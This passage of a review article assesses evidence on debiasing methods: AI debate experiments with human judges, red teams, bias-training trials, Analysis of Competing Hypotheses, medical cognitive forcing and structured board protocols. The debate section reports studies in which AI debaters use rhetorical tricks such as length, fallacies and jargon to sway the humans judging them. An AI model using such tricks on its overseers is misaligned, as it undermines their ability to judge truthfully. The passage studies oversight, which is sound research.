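| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

People who had a single adviser changed their minds more often than those who read a debate, but almost equally in both directions, and they ended up more confident. The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028).

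The 16-point gain still somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because people who read a debate had started below the 50% that guessing would give and so had more room to improve. Their final score, 53 right out of 92, is not reliably better than guessing. By a rough calculation from the counts, chance could easily explain the 9-point difference in final accuracy between the two groups. The 19-point difference in improvement would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, before adjusting for the number of comparisons in the study.

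Combining several judges produced the highest accuracy. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had read debates into groups of three who had read the same debate. Simple majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Votes weighted by confidence went from 45.8% to 65.3%. The two final figures differ by only two groups out of 72. Majority rule by itself would produce most of the advantage over a single judge, since three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time have a correct majority about 65% of the time.

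Letting judges talk to one another did not make them more accurate. Among 127 people who discussed the debate in small groups, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, while confidence rose from 66 to 71.

The study also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost as often as people who judged the claim they had read about. Carro and colleagues took this to suggest that the benefit transfers. However, the 58.4% score was not significantly better than chance. The true difference between the two groups could be anything from 15 points one way to 13 points the other, so their similar scores are weak evidence of transfer.

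The two studies fit the earlier pattern fairly well. Rahman's debaters had scientific sources, and the debaters in the newer study presumably knew more about exascale computing than the people reading their arguments. The AI judges in that study already knew most of the answers and mostly gained little. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most by supplying information the judge lacks, though they did not directly vary how much information the judge lacked.

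### When one side argues better

Debate can favour the truth only if judges respond more to good reasons than to good delivery. Khan and colleagues found that making both debaters more persuasive raised accuracy, but a different problem arises when only one side is more persuasive.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read an AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, drawing on the same pool of facts. In most debates, one side also used a rhetorical trick. It tried to anchor the reader on early information, used fallacies, used jargon or argued at greater length. The side using the trick was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

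The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Length had the largest estimated effect, at 11 points, but none of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one of six AI models, so the 8.6-point estimate applies to tricks selected because they had worked on a model. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side using a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% among everyone else, so noticing a trick may offer some protection.

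Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking first may be a real advantage, but there were only four stories, and each was always presented in the same order. The same gap could appear if the first speaker happened to have the guiltier-looking suspect in most of them. Averaged over the two orders, judges were right only about half of the time, even after a careful debate. Those who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things such as motive. That is only a correlation, but it would be easy to test whether telling judges to check the physical evidence first improves their accuracy.

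### A red team that argues alone

A red team that reports straight to a decision-maker is more like the single adviser than a debater. Rahman and colleagues looked separately at the sessions in which the adviser opposed the judge's first answer. When the adviser was right, 75% of the mistaken judges changed to the correct answer, but when the adviser was wrong, 51% of the judges who had been right gave up their answer.

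Whether such an opponent helps depends on how often the first judgement is right. Call that share p. A critic who always objects corrects 0.75 of the mistaken judgements and spoils 0.51 of the sound ones, so the gains and losses are equal when:

0.75(1 − p) = 0.51p, so p ≈ 0.60

Judges in these sessions were right 62.8% of the time at first, just above this point, and their accuracy fell to 58.7%. If the same rates applied to a board whose plans are sound 80% of the time, a lone critic would reduce that to about 54%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because people with a good record may be harder to talk out of a sound view. In the experiment, more confident judges abandoned correct answers less often. But counting the plans a critic overturns doesn't measure the critic's success unless somebody also counts how many of those plans were good.

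Debate changed fewer minds than a lone opponent did. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, debate corrected about 43% of wrong answers and turned about 13% of right answers wrong, so it would improve accuracy as long as fewer than about three-quarters of first judgements were right. Among the same judges, a lone opponent corrected 78% of wrong answers and turned 61% of right ones wrong, so it would help only if fewer than 56% of first judgements were right. A lone critic is therefore the better choice when most plans are bad, because nobody defends the mistakes. When most plans are reasonable, it is safer to let the sponsors answer the red team in front of a third person who decides.

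These rates come from online volunteers who had no stake in the claims, and from an AI adviser that had to argue its assigned answer regardless of the evidence. A red team that can report finding no serious problems should spoil fewer good decisions, because it would object more often when something is wrong than when nothing is. Many managers also hear from a red team after their own staff have argued for the plan for months. The experiments with debaters gave both sides equal time, and none tested a critic who speaks last and briefly to a judge who helped write the plan.

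## Trials of training people to resist bias

In the experiments on self-criticism, researchers told people to look for objections when they had a judgement to make. In ordinary work nobody prompts them, so they have to notice for themselves that a judgement needs a second look, which is what training tries to teach. A training trial can therefore test things that an experiment with a one-off prompt can't, such as whether people still argue against themselves weeks later, without a reminder, on a problem unlike those in the lesson.

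Daniel Kahneman doubted that training would help people resist bias. *Training to reduce cognitive bias may improve decision making after all* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024) quotes a 2018 interview in which he said that long training might teach people to reason when something cues them, but that everyday life rarely gives such cues and most people forget the rules once they are caught up in an argument.

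### One session with a game or a video

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a single training session could have a lasting effect. A US intelligence research agency funded the work and chose six biases that affect intelligence analysis. The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than one's peers) and the fundamental attribution error (attributing behaviour to character when circumstances explain it). The second covered anchoring, errors from representativeness, and projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does).

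Volunteers in Pittsburgh took a test of the three biases in their experiment. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a half-hour video or a computer game that took about an hour. The video defined the biases, gave examples and suggested remedies, such as considering alternative explanations. In the first game, players search for a missing neighbour and make decisions that tend to bring out the biases. After each level they learn how biased their decisions were, and they do practice problems with immediate feedback. The researchers gave everyone a second version of the test straight afterwards and a third online, 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second. About 240 people finished the laboratory session in each experiment, and about 80% of them took the last test.

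| Reduction in overall bias | Game, straight after | Game, weeks later | Video, straight after | Video, weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment | 32% | 24% | 26% | 19% |

The video was better than the game at teaching people to recognise and name the biases. In the first experiment, people who watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on a test of this knowledge, compared with 59 for people who played the game. But the game did more to reduce the biases themselves, so people who can name a bias evidently don't always avoid it. The game's advantage may come from its feedback and practice, or from taking half an hour longer.

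Morewedge and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to new kinds of problem. The game taught players about three forms of confirmation bias, but the test covered six. Immediately after playing, players had improved about as much on the untaught forms as on the taught ones, and the gains on the untaught forms remained eight weeks later.

Players may have learned a general skill, but they may also have improved partly by taking similar tests three times. The experiments had no untrained group to rule this out. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes later experiments by Rhodes and colleagues that did include one. People who watched an unrelated video were also less biased eight weeks later, though the games reduced bias more, so some of the improvement in the table probably came from practice.

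### An unannounced business case

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, used the game about the missing neighbour to test whether training affects a decision when people don't know that anyone is measuring their bias. Nearly all the students in three graduate programmes at the business school HEC Paris volunteered to play it, in sessions over a 20-day period. They also had to solve a business case in one of their ordinary classes, by which time some had already played the game and others had not. The case was not on the syllabus, different staff ran it, and nobody mentioned a connection with the game. After excluding 26 students who might have known the case, the researchers compared 182 trained students with 108 untrained ones.

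In the case, which resembles the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, each student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. The potential winnings favour racing. One chart shows the temperatures at which engines have failed, but has no clear pattern on its own. Another shows the temperatures of races without failures. The engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold weather, so the right decision is to withdraw, but students can see this only by comparing the two charts.

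Of the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained ones. The article reports this as a 29% reduction, but the abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the Association for Psychological Science's website gives 19%, which matches these percentages (13.4/72.2 ≈ 0.19). If training caused the whole difference, it changed the decisions of about one in seven or eight trained students.

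Students picked their own training dates, so those who trained early may have differed from the rest. They scored higher on a short test of whether people check their intuitive answers, although the game itself might have caused this. The difference in decisions remained when Sellier and colleagues controlled for this test, grades and work experience. It also remained when they compared only students who had trained within three days, two days or one day of the case, before or after. In the one-day comparison, 50.0% of the trained students and 85.7% of the untrained ones chose to race, but the test statistics imply that the second figure represents only 12 of 14 students. The three comparisons share many of the same students, so they are not independent.

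The evidence that the effect lasted is weak. Of the 57 students who trained about six or seven weeks before the case, 63.2% chose to race. That is 9 points below the rate among untrained students, a gap that chance could easily produce.

A larger problem is that students who had merely become more cautious would also have withdrawn. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, though the effect of training remained just significant after the researchers controlled for confidence (p = 0.047). In their written explanations, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07), but not reliably more arguments against it (1.23, compared with 1.08). They also paid no more attention to temperature, which was the key to the case. So the training seems to have led students to argue less for their first idea without helping them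 find the flaw in it. A second case, in which the data favoured racing, would show whether trained students reason better or just take fewer risks.

Korteling and colleagues raise a different objection. They suspect that the game, which drills players in looking for evidence against a hypothesis, taught students a trick for one kind of task but left their broader tendency to favour what they already believe. They also call the evidence marginal because the effect appeared in "about 19%" of students, but they misread the figure, which is the relative fall in the share who chose to race. Sellier and colleagues say in their 2024 article that the result comes from a single field experiment and needs replication.

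### Forecasting real events

The best-designed test of training used predictions about world events. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Each year, volunteers gave probabilities for 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date, and could change their answers until the outcome was known. The researchers randomly assigned them to training or no training. The training, which took less than an hour, taught people to start from how often similar events have happened, average independent estimates, update on new evidence and watch for common biases.

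The Brier scores in the table can range from 0 to 2, so someone who always answered 50% would score 0.5. The last column shows the gap between the groups divided by the spread of individual forecasters' scores, after adjusting for how hard each question was.

| Tournament | Forecasters (untrained, trained) | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, trained | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
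| Year 1, probability training | 152, 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| Year 1, scenario training | 152, 113 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| Year 2 | 194, 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.6 |
| Year 3 | 116, 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| Year 4 | 131, 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.3 |

The gain on any one question is small. On yes-or-no questions, always giving 56% to the answer that turned out to be right would score 0.39, and always giving 59% would score 0.34. But trained forecasters did better in all four years, at both the start and the end of each tournament, which lasted about nine months. The analysis includes only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, so if training affected which kinds of people dropped out, the remaining groups may no longer have been equivalent.

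Because the training had many parts, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from forecasters opposing their own judgement. In the first year, scenario training came closest to this, telling people to question their views, explore their assumptions and consider the best and worst cases. It worked as well as probability training, which focused on statistical reasoning. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick the principles they had used for each forecast they explained. Forecasts ticked for comparison classes were the most accurate, while those ticked for "other perspectives" were less accurate than most. This is only a correlation, and people may look for other perspectives mainly when they are struggling with a question.

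Untrained forecasters who returned for a second year were no more accurate than untrained newcomers. Training may have worked partly by getting people to revise their forecasts more often. In the third year, trained forecasters averaged 4.27 forecasts per question, compared with 1.90 for the untrained, and people who revised more often were more accurate.

### Recognising the same error in a different setting

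People may fail to use a lesson because they remember its example and not the principle behind it. Someone who has learned about sunk costs from a story about a cinema ticket may not think of it when a software project runs late. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, tried to solve this by teaching through analogy. Students compared stories that looked different but contained the same error, worked out what the stories had in common, recalled times they had made the error, and planned how to avoid it.

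The researchers randomly divided 154 Hungarian university students into two training groups and an untrained group. One training group learned about some biases by analogy and the rest from an ordinary presentation, which included techniques for avoiding them. The other training group learned about each bias by the opposite method. The sessions took about three hours.

Four weeks later, the students had improved only at avoiding a set of statistical errors, such as ignoring base rates and trusting small samples. Students who had learned about these errors by analogy did better than untrained students (p = 0.007), but not reliably better than students who had seen the presentation (p = 0.21). Trained students did not reliably improve on anchoring, framing, sunk costs, overconfidence or outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out). But the test had only one question per bias and about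 50 students per group, so it could have missed moderate gains. People may find it easier to learn a new statistical rule than to resist an impression such as an anchor.

A longer course had much larger effects. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, followed 113 students who took a critical thinking class for a semester and 284 who took other philosophy classes. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case to get students to commit to it. For example, a student might see that it makes no sense to stay in a failing relationship because of the effort already spent. For the rest of the semester, students worked on harder cases that called for the same rule, mixed in with cases for other rules. When students got one wrong, the teacher reminded them of what they had already agreed to.

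On the tests, students rated how strongly a set of facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). In one question, a country has spent four years and many lives on a war, and students rated those losses as a reason to go on fighting. Sixteen months after the course, trained students gave this argument an average of 1.86 and the others gave it 4.17. Trained students also did better on questions about mistaking correlation for cause, ignoring regression to the mean (the tendency for extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones) and overlooking better alternatives. At 16 months, the two groups' ratings differed by about 0.6 to 1.5 standard deviations.

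These figures probably overstate the benefit. Students chose their own classes, and only 28 of the 113 trained students took the last test. The questions had the same format as the earlier tests, and one of the researchers taught the class. However, the study included a check that the Paris experiment lacked. Two of the arguments were sound, so a student who had become suspicious of everything would rate them lower too. After 16 months, trained students rated both sound arguments somewhat lower than the other students did, averaging 5.57 against 6.27 for one and 3.68 against 4.17 for the other. The gaps on the flawed arguments were larger, so general scepticism probably explains some of the effect but not most of it.

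*Overcoming cognitive biases to develop students' critical thinking skills* (Mayenson Bremnes, Betrancourt and Sander, 2026) tested a 12-week course with 92 fifth-graders. The lessons covered confusing correlation with cause, confirmation bias and trusting a claim because an authority made it. The pupils improved on 14 of 16 tests. Their gains in distinguishing correlation from cause and in choosing trustworthy sources were significant in every version of the tests, but their gains on confirmation bias were significant in only two.

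### Why the average effect is smaller

Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials of training students to resist cognitive biases, with 10,941 participants. The average effect across the 41 trials whose results could be combined was g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). At that size, the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained students. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that weaknesses in its design or reporting could have distorted the result. It is also uncertain from these trials whether students apply the training outside the classroom.

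The review conflicts with the game experiments on which biases are hard to change. Swaryandini and colleagues found representativeness difficult to overcome, but of the six biases Morewedge and colleagues studied, it showed the largest lasting improvement, with d above 1 after 12 weeks. The reviewers' article about their work, *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, says that confirmation bias was almost impossible to change through education, while overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback.

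Part of the difference comes from how the researchers calculated the effects. The meta-analysis compared trained students with control groups, whereas Morewedge and colleagues compared people with their own earlier scores. Where their paper gives enough detail to check, d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of people's changes. People's scores before and after training tend to be similar, so the changes vary less than the scores do. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the changes is:

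√(2(1 − 0.8)) ≈ 0.63 of the standard deviation of the scores

A gain of half a standard deviation in the scores would then appear as d = 0.5/0.63 ≈ 0.79, even if some of the gain came from practice.

Selective publication can also make individual studies look impressive. Suppose training has a true effect of 0.26 and many teams test it with 50 people in each group. The standard error is about 0.2, so an estimate has to reach about 0.39 to be significant. Only about a quarter of the teams would get such a result, and their estimates would average about 0.51, nearly twice the true effect. If journals prefer significant results, readers will mostly see those studies. Swaryandini and colleagues found some risk of selective publication in their trials, so even 0.26 may be too high.

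The gap may also be partly real, because the average combines good training with bad. The reviewers found that educational games worked better than lectures, and Swaryandini says in a University of Queensland (2025) news release that teaching students about a range of biases was the most helpful approach. Morewedge and colleagues tested games that covered a range of biases, so a somewhat above-average effect would not be surprising. Training in the forecasting tournaments produced gains of 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, which were also at or above the average. These gains are more credible than the game results because the tournaments assigned people at random, included an untrained comparison group and scored forecasts against real outcomes.

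There is much less evidence on whether the effects of training last. Korteling and colleagues found only 12 articles that adequately tested people at least two weeks after training, and none of the follow-ups went beyond 12 weeks. Eleven tested games or videos, mostly for the same six biases. Only the Paris experiment met their standard for transfer, a hidden test of behaviour on a different and realistic problem. Games usually reduced bias more than videos, but in Rhodes and colleagues' second experiment, no game still did so after 12 weeks when compared with a video on the same biases. Three of the four articles that tested repeated sessions suggested that playing a game twice may reduce bias more than playing it once.

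## Tests of structured protocols with analysts, doctors and managers

Unlike bias training, a fixed protocol doesn't depend on people remembering to use what they learned. Intelligence agencies, hospitals and companies have adopted protocols to prevent much the same mistake, which is settling on an answer early and then fitting the evidence to it.

### Counting the evidence against each hypothesis

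Richards Heuer of the CIA devised Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), one of the best-known protocols in intelligence work. He sets out its eight steps in a chapter of the same name. He thought analysts usually pick the most likely explanation by intuition and then check whether the evidence supports it. The evidence often does, but they fail to notice that most of it would support other explanations too.

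In ACH, analysts first list every reasonable hypothesis, preferably in a group with different backgrounds. They then list the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but don't. They draw a grid with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Working along each row, they mark whether the item fits or contradicts each hypothesis. They delete items that fit all the hypotheses equally well. Heuer compares these to a patient's high temperature, which is a sign of illness but little help in working out which illness it is.

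Next, analysts rank the hypotheses. The one with the fewest contradictions is probably the most likely. The number of supporting items matters much less, because it is easy to find many for almost any reasonable idea. In the last three steps, analysts check whether the ranking depends on a few doubtful items, report how likely each hypothesis is, and name future events that would show their judgement was wrong.

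The ranking rule can mislead because contradictions vary in strength. Suppose that troops are gathering near a border, and analysts want to know whether this is an exercise or preparation for an attack. They have three reports:

| Report | Exercise | Attack | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field hospitals have received fresh blood | Contradicts | Fits | 20 times likelier if an attack is coming |
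| The government has announced an exercise | Fits | Contradicts | 1.5 times likelier if it is an exercise |
| Soldiers have told their families they will be home soon | Fits | Contradicts | 1.5 times likelier if it is an exercise |

The exercise has one contradiction and the attack has two, so the count favours the exercise. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand and the reports are independent, the odds of an attack are actually:

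20 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 20 / 2.25 ≈ 8.9 to 1

That is a probability of about 90%. Giving the strongest report a double mark would only produce a tie.

ACH also has no step for considering how likely each hypothesis was before the reports came in, an objection that a report from the US National Academies mentions. If an attack had been only a tenth as likely as an exercise beforehand, the odds after the reports would be about even. ACH also doesn't tell analysts what to do with items that repeat each other. If the soldiers were only passing on the government's announcement, the second and third reports would be a single piece of evidence.

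Heuer called the count a rough ranking, told analysts to weigh the important items more heavily, and insisted that they make the decision themselves rather than take it from the grid. He also suggested that they could replace the marks with the probability of seeing each item if the hypothesis were true. An analyst who multiplied those probabilities would be using Bayes' rule and would no longer need to count contradictions.

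### Tests of ACH

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested ACH with 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. A randomly chosen half got half a day of ACH training and were told to use the method. The others worked however they liked. All the analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe.

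The correct answer was Conda, which had a probability of 46%. Nine of the 25 ACH analysts (36%) chose it, as did 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%). Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. With so few people, the true effect of ACH could be anything from about 24 percentage points worse to 29 percentage points better.

The task was harder than it looks because the evidence alone could not settle it. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population shows how far the man's characteristics counted for or against it:

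| Tribe | Share of the population | Probability given all the evidence | Second figure divided by the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 0.75 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 1.5 |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 0.7 |

The man's characteristics supported Acanda and Conda about equally. Conda was nearly six times as likely only because it was a much bigger tribe, so an analyst who weighed all 12 clues perfectly but ignored the population shares would have had to guess. Only 3 of the ACH analysts used those shares, compared with 13 of the others. ACH may lead people to leave out base rates because its grid has no place for them, though it doesn't tell people to ignore them.

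ACH improved some of the work. The trained analysts were more likely to consider all 12 clues, and 20 took account of how well each clue separated the tribes, compared with 8 of the untrained analysts. But most didn't use the method as Heuer designed it. Only five ranked the tribes by contradictions alone, and 19 counted evidence both for and against them. Nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own grid, whereas all 16 untrained analysts whose reasoning the researchers could check reached conclusions consistent with it. The experiment therefore shows what analysts do after ACH training, which is what an agency needs to know, but is weaker evidence of how ACH would perform if they followed it exactly.

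Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that real intelligence problems are messier than this one, but argue that a method that fails on a neat problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. That argument is weaker for Heuer's first step, which is to list the possible explanations. He thought people did this poorly, but the experiment supplied all four. If ACH mainly helps by getting analysts to consider an explanation they would have missed, this experiment could not have shown it.

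Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used a task closer to ordinary casework. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check and statements from two informants, with ratings such as "completely reliable" or "reliability cannot be judged". Participants first gave the probability they attached to each phrase, so the researchers could work out what each person's own figures implied. Some then followed ACH step by step on screen, and the rest gave their judgements without it.

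ACH did not make people's judgements more logical on any of the measures. In both groups, the probabilities given to the two possibilities added up to well over 100%. Both groups were also far too cautious, giving probabilities that were on average only 13 points away from 50% when their own figures implied 33 points. The cases came in matched pairs in which the same evidence pointed in opposite directions, so a consistent person would have reversed the probabilities. ACH users were out by 22 points on average and the others by 18, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

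ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A report with a 50% chance of being true should favour neither side, but such reports moved the ACH scores about 30% as far as a fully reliable report did. Three of them could nearly cancel out one fully reliable report. The researchers did not ask the other group for comparable ratings, so they can't tell whether ACH caused this mistake or only revealed it. They also tested whether people reasoned consistently, which usually goes with accuracy but is not the same thing.

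Two other experiments tested whether ACH reduces bias. Martha Whitesmith tested the version that the Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence staff. Karvetski and Mandel report that she found it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students information either about ACH or about biases in general. The students read about a criminal suspect and chose 6 questions to ask from a list of 24. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, so there was little confirmation bias for ACH to remove. Only about a third of the students who had learned about ACH said they had used the grid.

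*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, an early test by Lehner and Adelman, reports the most favourable result. ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis, but not among experienced analysts, who were less biased to begin with. The experiment had only 24 participants, so the evidence for both findings is weak.

A protocol may also make people's errors more alike. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, had people judge probabilities before and after using ACH. Averages of several people's judgements were more accurate before ACH than after, and the gap grew with the number of people averaged, as it would if ACH pushed everyone towards the same mistake. Participants also tended to treat two clues that always occurred together as separate evidence, and did so more when the researchers made the overlap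 more obvious.

*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments and concludes that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, although parts of it might help. It advises agencies not to make analysts use ACH. David Mandel, one of its two authors, helped to run several of the experiments, so the review is not an independent check on them. But nobody seems to have produced better evidence in favour of ACH, although its supporters have had since 1999 to do so.

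Teaching analysts to calculate may work better than giving them a grid. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) taught 43 analysts to lay out a problem as a tree of counted cases. Before the lesson, 53% of them always chose the option they had rated more probable. Afterwards, 83% did. He had no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from practice, and he tested the analysts immediately, so the gain may not last. The method also needs numbers, which intelligence reports rarely contain.

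### Making doctors pause

Doctors get about 13 to 15% of diagnoses wrong, according to studies cited in *Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis* (Tung and Melchiorre, 2022). One common mistake is to stop looking too soon, as when a doctor finds one fracture on an X-ray and misses a second. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this by requiring the doctor to pause and do something specific, such as naming another possible diagnosis, before settling on an answer. Some hospitals and medical schools use a checklist for the same purpose.

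In a trial published in 2014, Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues taught cognitive forcing to senior medical students working in emergency medicine, then tested them on computer-based cases designed to provoke errors. Some cases tempted students to stop after finding one problem, and others to choose a diagnosis they had seen recently. The trained students did no better than untrained ones. However, the trial relied on students to apply the strategy themselves. It did not test stronger interventions, such as a hospital computer that blocks a diagnosis until the doctor has entered an alternative.

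In a 2019 trial, O'Sullivan and Schofield gave doctors written cases and had some of them work through a short list of prompts, including one to consider whether the opposite might be true. The prompts did not significantly reduce errors, although doctors thought they had helped.

Reviews that combine more studies are somewhat more positive. Lambe and colleagues reviewed 28 studies in 2016 and found that guided reflection was the most consistently successful method. In guided reflection, doctors go back over a case and list the findings that support and contradict each possible diagnosis. Tung and Melchiorre found 17 studies, with 1,530 participants, of methods meant to reduce bias in diagnosis. Eight reported better diagnoses, five reported no improvement, and four measured something else. Teaching people about biases improved accuracy in six of eight studies, teaching them strategies to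 reduce bias did so in four of seven, and tools such as checklists did so in four of six. Some studies used more than one method.

Counting successful studies has the same weakness as counting contradictions in ACH, because a small, weak study counts as much as a large, careful one. Here, the better studies were more favourable. Five of the seven that the reviewers rated good reported success, compared with only one of the four they rated poor. The mix of participants is a more serious limitation, since more than half were medical students and only 30 were fully qualified senior doctors. No study examined diagnoses of real patients in a clinic, and none followed participants long-term.

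### Shortcuts or missing knowledge

A pause can help only if the doctor knows the right answer but has overlooked it. A doctor who has never learned about a rare disease can't think of it by pausing. The value of cognitive forcing therefore depends on how many errors come from shortcuts rather than missing knowledge.

Studies of medical records suggest that many misdiagnoses involve errors in thinking. Mark Graber and colleagues, whose work Tung and Melchiorre cite, judged that cognitive factors had contributed to 74% of the misdiagnoses they examined. They attributed only 11 of the 320 cognitive errors they identified to faulty knowledge. Most of the rest were errors in putting information together. Other estimates of the share of misdiagnoses caused by cognitive errors range from 32% in general medicine to 92% in emergency departments. Differences between the departments probably explain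 some of the gap, but the researchers may also have defined cognitive errors differently.

The reviewers of these records also knew that the diagnosis had been wrong, which makes hindsight bias likely. In 2017 Laura Zwaan and colleagues asked doctors to look for biases in written cases that were identical except for their endings. The doctors found about twice as many biases when the ending implied that the diagnosis was wrong, and they often disagreed about which biases were present. Calling an error "premature closure" may therefore mean only that the doctor stopped before reaching the right answer. It doesn't show that the doctor would have reached that answer by continuing.

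A 2020 experiment by Sílvia Mamede and colleagues offers more direct evidence that knowledge matters. They tried to protect doctors against availability bias, in this case the pull of a diagnosis they had recently seen, by teaching them which findings distinguish diseases that look alike, without warning them about bias. This made the doctors less vulnerable, and Tung and Melchiorre suggest that teaching people how to reason may matter less than teaching them medicine. The bias did occur in this experiment, but knowledge reduced it, so an error can come from both a mental shortcut and a gap in knowledge.

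An invented example shows how little a forced pause may help. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 15 of every 100 patients, have the knowledge to diagnose a third of those 15 correctly, and think of the right answer in half of those cases if they pause. The pause then corrects 2.5 diagnoses. If it also leads them to abandon more than about 3% of the 85 correct diagnoses, it causes more errors than it corrects. Even when doctors keep their original diagnosis, having to name an alternative may lead them to order unnecessary tests.

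### Scoring the parts before the whole

Managers rarely find out whether a strategic decision was correct, so tests like those in medicine are hard to run. In 2019 Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed the Mediating Assessments Protocol, which borrows from research on job interviews. For example, a board considering whether to buy a company lists the separate factors that the decision depends on before it sees the analysis. These might include the strength of the company's products, the quality of its managers and whether the price is fair. Different people assess each factor from the facts, as independently as possible. The board then discusses and scores the assessments one at a time, and nobody gives an overall opinion until all the scores are in.

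Board members make the final decision without a formula. They can use their intuition, but only after they have seen all the parts. The protocol also doesn't require anyone to object to the deal, so it avoids the friction that devil's advocates cause.

It is aimed at the tendency of one strong impression to affect every other judgement. In Wong's experiment with suppliers, an old score for cost also changed people's ratings of quality and service. When this happens, six scores may contain little more information than one. Suppose that each of six scores has random error with a variance of 1, and the errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the error in their average is:

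(1 + 5r) / 6

If a general impression drives all six scores and r is 0.7, the variance of their average is 0.75 times that of a single score, so averaging removes only a quarter of the variance. If separate assessment reduces r to 0.2, the figure falls to 0.33. This benefit depends on people really working separately. A project team that has spent six months trying to make a deal happen will probably reach similar conclusions on every point, even if it writes them in separate chapters.

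Kahneman first used the idea in the 1950s, when he redesigned the Israeli army's interviews for recruits. He told interviewers to ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait before moving to the next. They complained that this turned them into robots, so he let them close their eyes at the end, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give an overall score. Both the sum of the six scores and the overall impression predicted soldiers' later performance much better than the old interviews had, so intuition seems to have worked well when it came after the separate scores.

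Later research on hiring supports the general approach. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a set scale. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed decades of studies and estimated that structured interviews have a correlation of 0.42 with job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. If interview scores and performance both follow the usual bell curve, the chance that someone who scores above the median will also perform above the median is:

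1/2 + arcsin(correlation)/π

This gives about 64% for structured interviews and 56% for unstructured ones, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The gain is useful to an organisation that hires hundreds of people, but it still leaves many mistakes.

The evidence on structured interviews is hard to apply to board decisions. The gain from these interviews may come from asking everyone the same relevant questions as well as from delaying the overall judgement. An employer can choose the questions by studying which answers predicted success among earlier recruits. A board that buys one company every few years has no such record and may assess the wrong things. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony relied mainly on the interview research and did not report a trial comparing boards that used the protocol with boards that did not.

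### Changing the judge or changing the setting

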